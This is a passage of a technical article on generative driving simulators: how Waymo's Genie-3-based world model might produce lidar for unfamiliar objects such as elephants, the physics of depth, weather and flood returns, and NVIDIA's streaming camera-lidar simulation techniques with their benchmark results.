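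By November 2026, Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto and HelloWorld had both combined a general video model with lidar output. Apollo World reuses at least a pretrained video autoencoder. Starting from general video therefore no longer sets Waymo's simulator apart, even among simulators that also produce lidar. These systems appeared after Waymo's announcement, so they don't show that Waymo was wrong about the industry in February.

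## How an object never scanned by lidar can get lidar returns

The elephant is the clearest example of Waymo's claim that knowledge from general video carries over to lidar. Waymo presents this transfer under the heading "Emergent Multimodal World Knowledge", but doesn't explain how the model generates lidar returns for an animal its cars have probably rarely or never scanned.

Post-training most likely teaches the model a general link between how surfaces look and how far away they are, though this is an inference because Waymo hasn't described the process. If the training data pair camera images with lidar scans, they contain millions of examples of that link. For example, the measured distances increase towards the edges of a tree trunk, where the bark curves away and the image darkens. The distance jumps where one of a dog's legs hides part of another, and a wheel and the road are at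 the same distance where they meet.

An elephant's legs are also rounded, overlap each other and stand on the ground, so a network could apply the same link to them. Video would supply the elephant's shape and movement, and the lidar recordings would supply the conversion into distances.

This works only if the network represents familiar and unfamiliar objects similarly. If it had learned a separate distance pattern for each type of object in the logs, it might generate a convincing elephant in the video but a lorry's point cloud in the lidar scan.

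The model could also have produced a good elephant in less impressive ways. Waymo's clips include a Texas longhorn, and if the company's logs contain cattle or horses, the model would have to generalize only fairly little to produce an elephant. Engineers could also have added computer-generated scans of 3D animal models to the training data. Waymo hasn't ruled out either possibility.

### Why the model needs a known length

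Suppose an elephant 3 metres tall and 6 metres long stands side-on to a scanner, 30 metres away, and the scanner takes a measurement every 0.2°. An object of size L at distance d spans an angle of

2 · arctan(L / 2d)

The elephant therefore spans 5.7° vertically and 11.4° horizontally, or about 29 rows and 57 columns of the range image, not counting the gaps between its legs.

An elephant twice as large and twice as far away spans the same angles, so its returns fall in the same grid cells, but every distance is doubled. A camera image alone doesn't determine the scale, so the model needs at least one length from elsewhere, such as the usual size of an elephant.

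The model could work out an elephant's size without any lidar scan of one. Videos of elephants beside vehicles are enough for it to learn that an elephant is about twice as tall as a car, and Waymo's lidar recordings contain the height of cars in metres.

On a real road, the sensors stay at the same height however large the elephant is, which gives the model two more clues. The table compares the two elephants for sensors 2 metres above a flat road.

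| | 3 m tall, 30 m away | 6 m tall, 60 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the range image | 29 rows, 57 columns | 29 rows, 57 columns |
| Angle between the horizon and the feet | 3.8° | 1.9° |
| Growth in the image after the car drives 10 m closer | 50% | 20% |

A depth network can estimate the distance to an unfamiliar object from where the object touches the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon found in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) that MonoDepth, an early depth network, ignored the apparent size of known obstacles and relied on their vertical position in the image. It could therefore estimate the distance to obstacles that weren't in its training data, but only if they had a strong edge where they touched the ground.

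An elephant on a dry road has a visible edge where it meets the ground, but the floating furniture in Waymo's flooded cul-de-sac does not. If the sensors are 2 metres above the road and the water is half a metre deep, the water's surface is 1.5 metres below them. A network that treated a sofa's waterline as contact with the road would place a sofa 15 metres away at 20 metres.

Estimating an object's distance from how much its image grows requires measuring how far the camera moved in metres. Fleet recordings include that measurement, but internet videos generally don't. *HelloWorld* describes a first training stage that accounts for this difference.

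Lenses cause a further ambiguity, because zooming in makes an elephant look larger, much as moving closer does. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, tested depth models by cropping photos and enlarging the crop to full size, as a phone's digital zoom does. Nothing in the scene moves, so the estimated distances should stay the same. Instead, zooming by a factor of s multiplied them by roughly s^(−α), where α = 0 is correct and α = 1 means the estimates shrink as if the camera had moved closer.

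On 800 images, α was 0.95 for the small version of Depth Anything V2, which has no information about the camera. It was between 0.31 and 0.36 for three models that estimate the lens from the image. The error almost vanished when Noor and Arifin gave the true lens settings to Depth Pro and DA3-Nested, which normally estimate them. It's unclear from this test whether the models rely on an object's size or its position, because zooming enlarges an elephant and moves its feet away from the horizon by the same factor.

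A 2× zoom produces the same picture as an unzoomed photo of a scene squashed to half its depth, so a model that misjudges the lens can get the depth wrong. Waymo knows the lenses on its own cars, so it can avoid this error in the views it generates. The lens settings for Genie 3's training videos are probably unknown, and people often film wild animals with long lenses. A model that misjudged those lenses could learn that elephants are shorter from head to tail than they really are.

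Scale is also what current depth models most often get wrong. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,406 images of everyday scenes, some of them both with and without the true lens settings. It counted an image as a failure if the model placed fewer than half of the pixels within a factor of 1.25 of their true distance. In 78.8 per cent of failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong. Even the best result included failures on 7.7 per cent of images.

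Road scenes are easier for these models. MoGe-3, one of the best, failed on 0.3 per cent of images from KITTI, a driving dataset, but on 5.5 per cent from ETH3D, which covers indoor and outdoor scenes, although its average accuracy on the two was almost the same. Jiang and colleagues also compared pictures of the same tables with and without objects on them, and 10 of the 11 models had a smaller scale error with the objects present. That fits the idea that familiar objects help to set the scale, but the objects also added texture and edges, which may have helped too.

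Knowledge of typical sizes can also mislead a model. According to *SpatiaLab* (2026), vision-language models shown toy miniatures or architectural models tend to assume the usual proportions and ignore the geometry in the image. Waymo's car-sized tumbleweed could cause the same mistake. A tumbleweed 2 metres wide at 20 metres looks as wide as an ordinary 1-metre one at 10 metres, so a lidar scan based on the usual size would put it at half the correct distance. The pedestrian in a T. rex costume could be placed too far away, because a real T. rex would have to be much more distant to look the same size.

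### What image and video generators have learned about depth

The proposed explanation holds only if a model can learn about 3D shape from ordinary video. A limited amount of distance data must also be enough for the model to turn what it learned into measurements, even for scenes unlike those in the distance data.

In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested video models directly for 3D information. They kept several models unchanged and trained a separate network to predict 3D points, depth and camera positions from the models' internal features. This network had only four attention layers, so accurate predictions would suggest that the features already contained much of the geometry.

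The best video generator Huang and colleagues tested, Wan2.1-14B, did about as well as Fast3R, a model trained specifically for 3D reconstruction. On large, cluttered scenes that Fast3R hadn't trained on, the average point error was 1.05 with Wan's features and 1.38 with Fast3R's. Fast3R did slightly better on single objects from a dataset it had trained on, with an error of 0.26 against Wan's 0.28. Every scene was scaled to a standard size, so these errors aren't in metres. The reference geometry came from another neural network, so the errors measure differences from that network's output, not from physical measurements.

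One of their comparisons is between the video generator CogVideoX and Aether, a version of it with further training on 3D tasks, mostly in synthetic scenes. The further training reduced point error on large scenes from 1.75 to 1.57 but slightly increased it on single objects, from 0.49 to 0.50. Waymo's post-training on roads might likewise improve the geometry of streets but worsen that of objects such as elephants.

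In *Video Generative Models as Geometry Learner* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested how much distance data a video generator needs. They adapted Stable Video Diffusion to treat a depth map as one of the frames that follow a photo. They trained the adapted model, GeoNeXt, on 59,000 computer-generated images of rooms and city streets, then tested it on five datasets of real photos.

GeoNeXt's average depth error was 8.2 per cent on KITTI and 5.6 per cent on ETH3D. Depth Anything V2, a specialist model trained on 62.6 million images, had errors of 7.4 and 13.1 per cent. GeoNeXt used about a thousandth as many training images, with no real photos in its depth training, yet came close to Depth Anything V2 on KITTI and beat it on ETH3D. *ICDepth* (2026) reports a similar reduction in training data for video, using 6 to 13 times fewer frames than competing generative methods.

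GeoNeXt is further evidence for generating images and distances together. When Yang and colleagues no longer had the model regenerate the photo alongside its depth map, the error on indoor scenes rose from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent. However, they adjusted the scale and offset of every depth map to fit the true depths before scoring it, so the results show that the proportions transferred but don't measure accuracy in metres.

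In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tested estimates of distance in metres. They adapted Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to represent distance as colour, creating a model called Vision Banana. All the depth data came from simulation, and the model received no information about the camera. Waymo thanks Songyou Peng, one of the three project leads, among other Google DeepMind staff in its announcement, but this doesn't show that Waymo used the method.

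Across six datasets of real images, Vision Banana placed an average of 88.2 per cent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 82.3 per cent for UniK3D, a specialist model. This is good evidence that a generator can learn real distances from artificial examples. The adaptation did little harm to image generation. Human raters preferred Vision Banana to the original model 53.5 per cent of the time for new images and 47.8 per cent for edited ones. Gabeur and colleagues mixed a small amount of the new data into the original training data, which helps a model keep its earlier abilities.

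The results on roads were uneven. Vision Banana scored 91.5 per cent on KITTI but only 64.3 per cent on nuScenes, another driving dataset, where UniK3D reached 84.0. The colour scale may be part of the reason. It converts a distance d in metres to a position between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

The first 10 metres take up 75 per cent of the scale, while 30 to 60 metres takes up only about 4 per cent. A small colour error can therefore become a large distance error far from the car. The scale was the same for KITTI, though, so it can't be the whole explanation.

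Generators do much worse when researchers don't train them on depth. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, asked several to draw a greyscale depth map. Even after adjusting for scale and offset, Nano Banana Pro's error on 500 KITTI images was 17.7 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent for Depth Anything V2. This suggests that Nano Banana Pro had already learned some geometry but needed further training to express it accurately.

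Another generator, Qwen-Edit-2511, had an error of only 8.9 per cent, but its developers had included depth examples in its training. Di and colleagues note that other companies may have done the same without disclosing it. The same doubt applies to Genie 3, because Google DeepMind describes its training data only in general terms. If that data included depth maps, some of the knowledge that Waymo attributes to 2D video came from 3D data.

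### Evidence from real animals

All these tests of generators use unfamiliar datasets, but the datasets mostly show familiar things such as rooms, buildings and streets. They don't test whether a generator can estimate distances for a type of object that was missing from its depth data.

*WildDepth-v2* (Aamir, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with real lidar scans and camera images of 29 animal species, including lions. On 20,869 sightings of animals in an English safari park, distance estimates from the depth model MoGe-2 were off by an average of 14.6 per cent, or about 4.4 metres for an animal 30 metres away. When Aamir and colleagues corrected the estimates with lidar points from the animals themselves, the error fell to 5.2 per cent.

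Much of the error was again in the scale. In tests that tracked animals over time, MoGe-2 placed them 2.2 metres from their true positions. Using lidar to correct the scale once, in the first frame, and keeping that correction for the rest of the sequence reduced the error to 0.52 metres. A simulated elephant could likewise have a convincing shape and gait in the lidar scan but be several metres from its position in the camera images. However, MoGe-2 isn't a video generator, and a model trained on Waymo's matched recordings might estimate distances better.

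Results from drone footage are worse. According to *WildBox* (2026), two existing methods failed to place savanna animals correctly in 3D without extra training, and depth remained the largest source of error even after training on drone footage. A drone's height varies, so the ground-contact clue that works for cars is probably unreliable for drones. Distance is also a problem for cars. In the long-range tests in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), every method that estimated depth from single images placed distant surfaces too close.

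### What video can't teach about infrared light

A correct shape at the correct distance still isn't a complete lidar scan. For a matte surface that fills the laser beam, a standard formula gives the strength of the echo:

P ∝ ρ · cos θ · e^(−2αr) / r²

Here r is the distance and θ is the angle at which the beam meets the surface, measured from the perpendicular. Both follow from the object's shape and position, so a model could infer them from video. The model also needs the reflectivity ρ and the loss of light per metre of air, α, at the scanner's infrared wavelength, but ordinary video records only visible light.

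A material's reflectivity can differ sharply between visible and infrared light. Snow, which looks white to a camera, reflects most light at a wavelength of 905 nanometres but little at 1,550. Lidars for cars commonly use one or the other, and Waymo's announcement doesn't specify a wavelength. The model would have to infer the reflectivity of an elephant's skin from something in the logs that looks similar, perhaps dusty concrete or a horse. A mistake would change the intensity values and, at long range, which pulses produce returns.

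**Fog** is probably the easiest kind of bad weather to transfer from camera to lidar. Its droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible and near-infrared light, so they block both to a similar extent, and the loss of contrast in the camera image indicates how dense the fog is. If visibility is 100 metres, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent, the extinction coefficient α is about 0.03 per metre. The image of an elephant 30 metres away keeps 41 per cent of its contrast. The laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo keeps only 17 per cent of its clear-air strength. An echo from 60 metres keeps less than 3 per cent.

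Waymo's logs presumably include plenty of San Francisco fog, so the model could learn how fog affects lidar from real scans and apply that to new objects. That would fit NVIDIA's weather experiment, in which adding fog changed the generated lidar sensibly but adding a sandstorm hardly changed it.

Falling snow both adds and removes lidar returns. A flake close to the scanner can reflect part of a pulse, while the rest continues to the road and produces a second echo. Sensor2Sensor's range images keep only one of these echoes. Video shows flakes as specks or streaks, but not which ones would trigger a return or how much they would stretch the echo. Lidar data for Waymo's clip of light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge therefore has to include the effects of falling flakes as well as the snow on the road.

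A lidar scanner may get no return from the surface of smooth flood water. A beam sent from 2 metres above the water reaches the surface 20 metres away at a very shallow angle. About 54 per cent of the light reflects forwards, away from the car, and most of the rest enters the water. Ripples, mud or floating debris can scatter some light back to the scanner.

The reflected pulse can also create a false point. If a house stands 10 metres beyond the spot where the beam meets the water, the pulse hits its wall 1 metre above the surface and can return along the same path. The scanner calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it records a point 1 metre below the water. The two reflections off the water reduce the echo to about 29 per cent of the strength it would otherwise have, which may be enough to detect. A model that had learned only that a road is a solid surface would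 instead produce a smooth sheet of returns across the flooded cul-de-sac.

**Fire** affects cameras and lidar differently. Smoke particles are often smaller than the laser's wavelength and block infrared light less than visible light, so lidar may detect a wall that the smoke hides from the camera. Flames look bright and sharply outlined but have no solid surface, and any lidar return from them depends on their soot. A model that applied the usual link between appearance and distance could wrongly show flames as a solid obstacle in its lidar data.

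These are calculations and general expectations, not measurements of Waymo's lidar. Readers can't tell from Waymo's interactive lidar viewers whether the model simulates floods, snowfall or smoke accurately.

Visual knowledge can even make simulated lidar less realistic by removing errors that real scans contain. *MetricAnything* (2026) describes a test vehicle in rain and fog, where a depth model ignored errors in its depth input and estimated the scene from visual cues. That is useful in a car, but a simulator that cleaned up scans this way would make the test too easy, because the Waymo Driver has to cope with flawed scans in bad weather.

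### A test with withheld objects

Waymo could test the transfer with a type of object its cars have often scanned, such as horses. Engineers would remove every recording of a horse from the post-training data but leave horses in Genie 3's video training. They would then give the model real camera footage of horses and compare the generated lidar with the real scans from the same moments.

The result would need to be compared with those of two other models. A Genie-based model trained with the horse recordings would show how accurate the scans can be. A model trained without them, starting from random weights, would show how well the network does without general video. If the proposed explanation is right, the Genie-based model that never received a horse scan should be nearly as accurate as the first and clearly better than the second. Repeating the test with recordings of all four-legged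 animals removed would show how much the model had relied on scans of cows and dogs.

Engineers should also score each property of the scan separately. They could first measure the error in scale, then correct it and measure the remaining error in shape, and finally compare echo strength and missing returns. A single combined score could hide that a model does well on shape but fails on echo strength.

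Other researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment with an open video model. The recordings by Aamir and colleagues provide real scans of wild animals, though their lidars scan in a different pattern from Waymo's. Floods and smoke require separate measurements, because a model that generates accurate returns for horses could still put false returns on water. Waymo could park one of its cars beside a flooded street, record the real returns, and compare them with a scan generated from the car's camera images.

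## Steering the simulated drive and running it for longer

A simulated encounter with an elephant is a useful test only if engineers can decide what happens around the elephant and the Waymo Driver can respond. Waymo says engineers can control its world model through driving actions, scene layout and language.

Driving actions set the simulated car's path and speed. They are useful for answering questions about the Driver's decisions, such as whether it "could have safely driven more confidently instead of yielding".

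Scene layout covers the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Engineers can vary it to test the limits of the Driver. For example, a car that travels at 12 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. Engineers could have a pedestrian step out 25 metres ahead, then 20, then 15, to find out when the Driver can no longer stop in time. A fleet could hardly record the same street three times with only the pedestrian's distance changed.

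A text prompt can change the time of day or the weather, or describe an entirely new scene. Prompts are the most flexible control but the least exact, because a prompt for snow doesn't specify how deep the snow is or which lane markings it covers. A prompt also changes only what the sensors record. A real car takes longer to stop on ice, but a model that generates images and scans doesn't calculate how well the tyres grip. The simulator needs a separate vehicle model to do that, and Waymo's announcement doesn't mention one.

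Engineers often need to change one thing in a simulation and keep the rest the same. If the Driver brakes late in simulated rain but not in sunshine, engineers can attribute the late braking to the rain only if the same cars are parked in the same places in both runs. Waymo hasn't published measurements of how closely its model follows the controls or how well it preserves everything else.

### Replaying a drive in which the car yielded

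Suppose a Waymo car reaches a 30-metre stretch of street where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle. An oncoming van is 50 metres beyond the far end, so the car waits. At 5 metres per second, the van takes 16 seconds to clear the stretch, and the car then drives on. Engineers want to know whether the wait was necessary.

The simulation starts from the recorded approach, but the car continues at 5 metres per second instead of stopping to wait. It leaves the narrow stretch after 6 seconds, 4 seconds before the van arrives, so the wait looks unnecessary. But if the van's driver speeds up to 8 metres per second, the van arrives after 6.25 seconds, only a quarter of a second after the car has left.

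The van's driver was responding to a car that had stopped, so the recording can't show what the driver would have done if the car had kept going. The simulated outcome therefore depends on scene layout as well as driving actions. Engineers have to try several behaviours for the van or use a traffic model to select one. Waymo doesn't explain how it handles this.

The sensor data also has to change from the moment the car fails to stop. In the recording, the car stands still and the van gets half a metre closer with each lidar sweep, of which there are 10 per second. In the new version, both vehicles are moving and the van gets a metre closer with each sweep.

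This is a fairly easy case for a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scene. The real car drove through the same gap 16 seconds later, so its sensors recorded the parked cars from almost every position the simulation needs. A route through a street the car never entered is much harder.

### Gaussian splatting or generation

Waymo argues that purely reconstructive methods such as Gaussian splatting break down visually when the new route differs too much from the recorded one, because they lack observations. For example, if the recorded car drove straight across a junction and the simulated car turns left, the recording contains only a brief, slanted view of the side street. Waymo says its own "fully learned" model stays realistic in such cases.

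Reconstruction can also fail on the original route if engineers move other vehicles. According to *ReinDriveGen* (2026), moving a vehicle uncovers areas that no camera recorded, which leaves visible holes. The vehicle's shadow also stays behind, because the reconstruction stores shadows as part of the scene's colours.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) tests how leaving the recorded route affects simulated video. NVIDIA compared two of its own simulators, NuRec, which uses Gaussian splatting, and OmniDreams, which generates camera video. It let driving programs choose their own paths, replayed each path in both simulators, and grouped the videos by average distance from the recorded path. Close to that path, the two simulators had similar Fréchet video distances (FVD, where lower is better). Farther away, NuRec's FVD got worse rapidly, while OmniDreams's stayed much steadier.

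This supports Waymo's argument about realism, but FVD doesn't measure whether the simulated street matches the real one. A generator can fill an unseen side street with convincing houses and leave out a driveway that cars really pull out of. A splat reconstruction tends to go blurry or show holes where it lacks data, so engineers can tell that something is missing. It is also constrained by real measurements close to the recorded route, and NVIDIA uses NuRec as a stand-in for reality within 4 metres of that route.

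The results for lidar are mixed. Che and colleagues compared LidarVerse, their lidar-only world model, with three methods that reconstruct each scene separately. Every method received 4 real sweeps out of each group of 20 and had to produce the other 16. Across 202 drives, the mean range error was 1.25 metres for LiDAR-RT, a reconstruction method based on Gaussians, and 1.41 metres for the fast version of LidarVerse. On the 20 drives that covered the most distance, LidarVerse had the lower error, 1.79 metres against 2.28. LiDAR-RT needed 76 minutes to fit each scene, while LidarVerse needed no fitting. However, all the missing sweeps came from the recorded route, where real scans exist for comparison, so the test doesn't show which method is more accurate elsewhere.

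Developers can also combine reconstruction and generation:

- **Repairing the rendered images.** *SymDrive* (2025) renders a splat reconstruction and cleans up the result with a diffusion model. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to do the same, starting from the flawed image instead of random noise.
- **Improving the reconstruction with generated views.** FreeSim, as *GA-Drive* (2026) describes it, adds generated views near the recorded route first and then works outwards. ReconDreamer trains a repair model on pairs of flawed renderings and real video, then uses its output to improve the reconstruction, according to *ReconDreamer#* (2026).
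- **Using the reconstruction as a guide.** *HorizonForge* (2026) turns the recording into editable splats and surface meshes. Engineers can move the vehicles before a video model generates the final images.
- **Generating first and reconstructing afterwards.** *Drive2Gauss* (2026) generates driving video along with depth and motion, and converts the result into Gaussians.

Hybrids keep more of the measured scene than pure generation does, but *ReinDriveGen* reports that they often produce blurred details or errors in shape. A repair step can also create a mismatch between the image and the lidar data. If it moves the edge of a van in the image, a lidar scan calculated from the original splats still has the edge in its old place.

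### How the controls enter OmniDreams

Waymo hasn't explained how its controls enter the model, but NVIDIA has explained this for OmniDreams. NVIDIA built OmniDreams by further training its general video model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. OmniDreams generates one camera view or four matching ones, but no lidar. It receives a starting image, a text description, its memory of recent frames and a drawing of the road and traffic, which NVIDIA calls a world-scenario map.

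The drawing shows lane lines, crossings, poles, signs and boxes around road users, as they would appear through each camera's lens. A box's shading indicates which way the vehicle faces. A small network converts the drawing into tokens that the video model processes together with the image tokens. The text enters through separate attention layers and controls properties such as weather and lighting.

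Driving actions also reach the video model through the drawing. When the driving program steers, the simulator moves the car and redraws the map from its new position. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the car 1 metre to the left shifts a sign 20 metres ahead by 50 pixels to the right, and one 100 metres ahead by 10 pixels. The drawing already includes these shifts, so the video model doesn't have to infer how steering changes the view.

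However, the drawing can conflict with unusual objects. When NVIDIA edited such objects into the starting image without adding boxes for them, the videos had visible flaws and inconsistent motion. NVIDIA then trained another version with the boxes of moving road users randomly removed, so it learned to continue an object's motion from the images alone. In this version, the inserted objects moved plausibly, but engineers can't set an exact path for an object without a box. Waymo used language control to create unusual scenes, including the elephant. Waymo doesn't say whether engineers can also choose where the elephant walks.

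### Closing the loop

OmniDreams generates what the cameras record, while a separate simulator, AlpaSim, coordinates the drive. With the four-camera version, each round works as follows:

1. A driving program, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, receives the latest images and plans a path. A traffic model plans paths for the other road users.
2. AlpaSim calculates where everyone will be during the next 16 frames.
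3. OmniDreams receives a drawing of the scene for each of those frames and generates the images.
4. AlpaSim delivers each image at the moment a real camera would have recorded it, and the next round begins.

At 30 frames per second, a round covers 533 milliseconds. All movements in a round have to be set before its images are generated, so a driving program may be unable to react for half a second after a pedestrian steps out. A car at 12 metres per second covers 6.4 metres in that time. In the test with pedestrians at 25, 20 and 15 metres, this delay alone could change the result. The single-camera version generates 8 frames per round, which halves the delay, and NVIDIA hopes eventually to generate one frame at a time.

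OmniDreams generates a single 1280 × 704 view at 68 frames per second on one of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, more than twice as fast as real time. Four views run at 12 frames per second on one processor and 105 on sixteen. These speeds depend on a lightweight decoder. With it, the single-camera model's FVD worsened from 24.8 to 45.4, and a vehicle detector's score on the generated images fell from 0.400 to 0.376. NVIDIA acknowledges that OmniDreams needs much more computation than reconstruction.

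In a closed-loop test, NVIDIA ran four driving programs for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes. One was built from OmniDreams, and the others were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras. Ranking the programs by total collisions and road departures gave the same order in OmniDreams and NuRec. The OmniDreams-based program did best, and Alpamayo did worse with fewer cameras.

This is weaker evidence that the simulator is a faithful substitute for the real world than *NVIDIA OmniDreams* claims. A simulator wouldn't have to be very accurate to show that a driving program does worse with fewer cameras. The test also counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded route, while the main reason to use a generative simulator is to go farther from that route.

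### Why long simulations are difficult

Waymo gives negotiating passage in a narrow lane as an example of a scene that needs a long simulation. In the street with the van, the wait alone lasted 16 seconds. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable.

The computing problem comes from attention. If every frame can use every other, the computation grows with the square of the clip's length. The stability problem is drift. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) describes its usual signs in video as shifting colours and textures, and movement that gradually stops. A driving program might cope with a faded road, but traffic that slows down for no reason would change the test.

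Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto, the streaming version of NVIDIA's camera–lidar model Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto, combines several published remedies. It generates each frame without access to future frames, uses fewer denoising steps, is trained on its own output and limits how much history it stores.

### Causal attention

In Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto, an early frame can use information from later ones, which don't exist yet in a closed loop. **Causal attention** blocks this information by setting the match scores for future positions to minus infinity before the model turns the scores into weights, so those positions get zero weight.

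Causal attention also saves computation. Earlier frames no longer depend on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same and the model can store them in a KV cache for reuse.

Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto generates data in chunks of 0.4 seconds, each with 12 frames per camera and 4 lidar sweeps. Within a chunk, all the frames from one camera can influence each other.

NVIDIA first trains this causal model with real recordings as the history. This method, called teacher forcing, leaves the model unprepared for its own errors. For OmniDreams, NVIDIA instead adds random noise to the recorded history, a method called diffusion forcing. *Relax Forcing* (2026) explains that this helps only partly because random noise doesn't resemble the errors a model makes. For example, a generated lorry can grow by 10 centimetres and still look sharp. In OmniDreams, the switch to causal attention with diffusion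 forcing lowered the vehicle detection score from 0.378 to 0.221.

### Training on generated history

**Self-forcing** makes the model continue from its own output during training. Sensor2Sensor's DAgger training does this too, but it needs a real next frame as the correct answer, and a freely running simulation has none.

Self-forcing gets around this by comparing generated clips with real driving in general. It uses two additional networks. The first has learned from real clips and stays fixed, while the second keeps learning from the model's current output. Training adds noise to a generated clip x̂, and both networks estimate what the clean clip looked like. The new target for the model is

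x̂ − (f_gen − f_real) / a

where f_real is the estimate from the first network, f_gen is the estimate from the second, and a scales the correction. Suppose the model tends to place walls too far away. The first network might estimate a wall at 20.0 metres and the second at 20.3. The difference shows which way the output departs from real data, so the target moves the wall closer. In practice, the calculation uses latents instead of distances.

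After self-forcing, OmniDreams's vehicle detection score rose to 0.400, higher than before the switch to causal attention. NVIDIA attributes part of the improvement to the high-quality videos it selected for this stage.

Self-forcing reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports that errors still build up severely once a video runs longer than the clips used in training. For OmniDreams, NVIDIA repeated the training with a fixed network that had learned from longer clips. The table gives the FVD for each part of a 20-second simulation.

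| Clips the fixed network learned from | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Long | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

Longer clips helped most at the end of the 20 seconds, but the score still nearly tripled over that time. NVIDIA says quality remains decent even after minutes, but these scores don't cover runs that long.

*Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) identifies one remaining cause. To save memory during training, standard self-forcing doesn't trace an error in a later frame back to the information the model stored earlier. The model therefore learns to use its stored history but not to store what later frames will need. In long videos, the viewpoint can suddenly jump, the scene can break, or objects can gradually turn into different ones. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes the same restriction.

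### Fewer denoising steps

Self-forcing requires a model to generate many clips during training, which would take too long with dozens of denoising steps per frame. NVIDIA therefore reduces Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto to four steps before self-forcing begins, while OmniDreams needs only two.

For Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto, NVIDIA uses a form of distillation called consistency training. Let x_τ be a partly noisy chunk of sensor data, where τ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for clean data. The network predicts a direction v, which gives an estimate of the clean data:

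f(x_τ, τ) = x_τ − τ · v(x_τ, τ)

The slower model then removes some of the noise, producing x_s at a lower noise level s. Both versions should lead to the same clean result, so training reduces the difference

‖f(x_τ, τ) − f(x_s, s)‖²

Once the estimates agree at every noise level, the model can turn pure noise into a nearly finished result in one step. It then adds a smaller amount of noise and repeats the step, which corrects details.

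NVIDIA used 3,200 updates for causal training, 900 for consistency training and 300 for self-forcing, compared with the 100,000 that produced the slower model. Too little self-forcing left objects floating in the air, while too much made the video flicker.

*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* compares the two models on simulations that began without real images.

| Measure | Slower model | Streaming model |
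|---|---|---|
| Image FID (lower is better) | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| FVD (lower is better) | 488 | 480 |
| Geometric error between overlapping cameras (lower is better) | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Lidar feature distance (lower is better) | 12.8 | 20.1 |
| Lidar layout distance (lower is better) | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Lidar change between sweeps, vehicles (real lidar = 1) | 2.53 | 3.59 |
| Objects that received enough lidar points | 88.5% | 81.6% |
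| Lidar object detection score (F1, higher is better) | 0.237 | 0.188 |

The conversion hardly changed the FID and FVD scores, but it made the lidar clearly worse. Afterward, vehicle shapes in the generated scans changed more than three and a half times as much between sweeps as they do in real lidar. NVIDIA lists improving lidar after distillation as a priority for future work.

In a separate set of 319 scenes, human raters also gave the streaming model a lower average score for video quality, 1.39 out of 3 compared with 1.72 for the slower model. But they rated the streaming model's traffic lights and signs higher.

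With seven cameras and lidar, the streaming model runs at 16.7 frames per second on 16 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors. This is little more than half of real-time speed, so one hour of simulated driving takes about 28 processor-hours. Each camera image is only 832 × 480 pixels. This speed works for software tests, where the simulator can pause its clock, but is too slow for a person driving live. With one camera and no lidar, the model just reaches real-time speed on a single processor.

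NVIDIA made these measurements with prepared inputs and no driving program in the loop. The company says the model's usefulness for testing such programs has to be validated separately.

### Remembering frames and places

A KV cache that kept every frame would grow throughout the simulation, so Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto keeps only the opening frames and a moving window of recent ones. The opening frames help preserve the scene's appearance, and the recent frames contain the current motion.

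The window can be very short. In OmniDreams, it covers 0.8 seconds with one camera and just over a second with four. If the simulated car drives round the block, the map puts the lanes back in the right place, but the window no longer contains any frames of the houses, so the model may generate different houses.

The fast version of LidarVerse generates lidar data four sweeps at a time, using causal attention, self-forcing and four denoising steps. It produces about 11 sweeps per second on one NVIDIA H100 processor, slightly more than the real scanner's 10. Its KV cache holds only nine sweeps, so Che and colleagues added a memory of places, a separate 3D grid that stores older geometry in cubes 15 centimetres wide.

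After each group of sweeps, the software adds the generated points to the grid, whose cubes stay fixed in the simulated world. Before the next group, it converts the stored points into a range image from the scanner's new position and feeds that image to the model. A lamp post can therefore reappear in the right place long after its data has left the KV cache.

A memory like this can also preserve mistakes, so the software uses a cube only after points have appeared in it in at least three sweeps. Stored points can also become outdated. When a parked car drives away, for example, the beams reach the wall behind where it stood. If later measurements around a stored point reach more than 75 centimetres beyond it, the software counts this as evidence that the object has gone, and it deletes the cube the second time this happens.

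Che and colleagues also tried using every new point immediately. This gave the most consistent sweeps but less realistic scans, probably because the model kept repeating its own errors. When they removed the spatial memory altogether, the scans became much less consistent over time, but their feature distance hardly changed, so a test that measured only realism would have missed the benefit of the memory.

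In simulations of 129 sweeps, or about 13 seconds, LidarVerse had a feature distance of 25.0 (lower is better). Che and colleagues' rebuilt version of Sensor2Sensor scored 38.0 and ran about 27 times slower. LidarVerse stayed fairly stable even though it had trained on clips of only 21 sweeps. But a car rarely returns to a street within 13 seconds, so these simulations barely test long-term memory. Che and colleagues also haven't tested LidarVerse in a complete closed loop, and it doesn't generate camera images or data from several lidars at once.

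LidarVerse's 3D grid brings it closer to reconstruction. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model of the scene, and Waymo hasn't said whether it added one.

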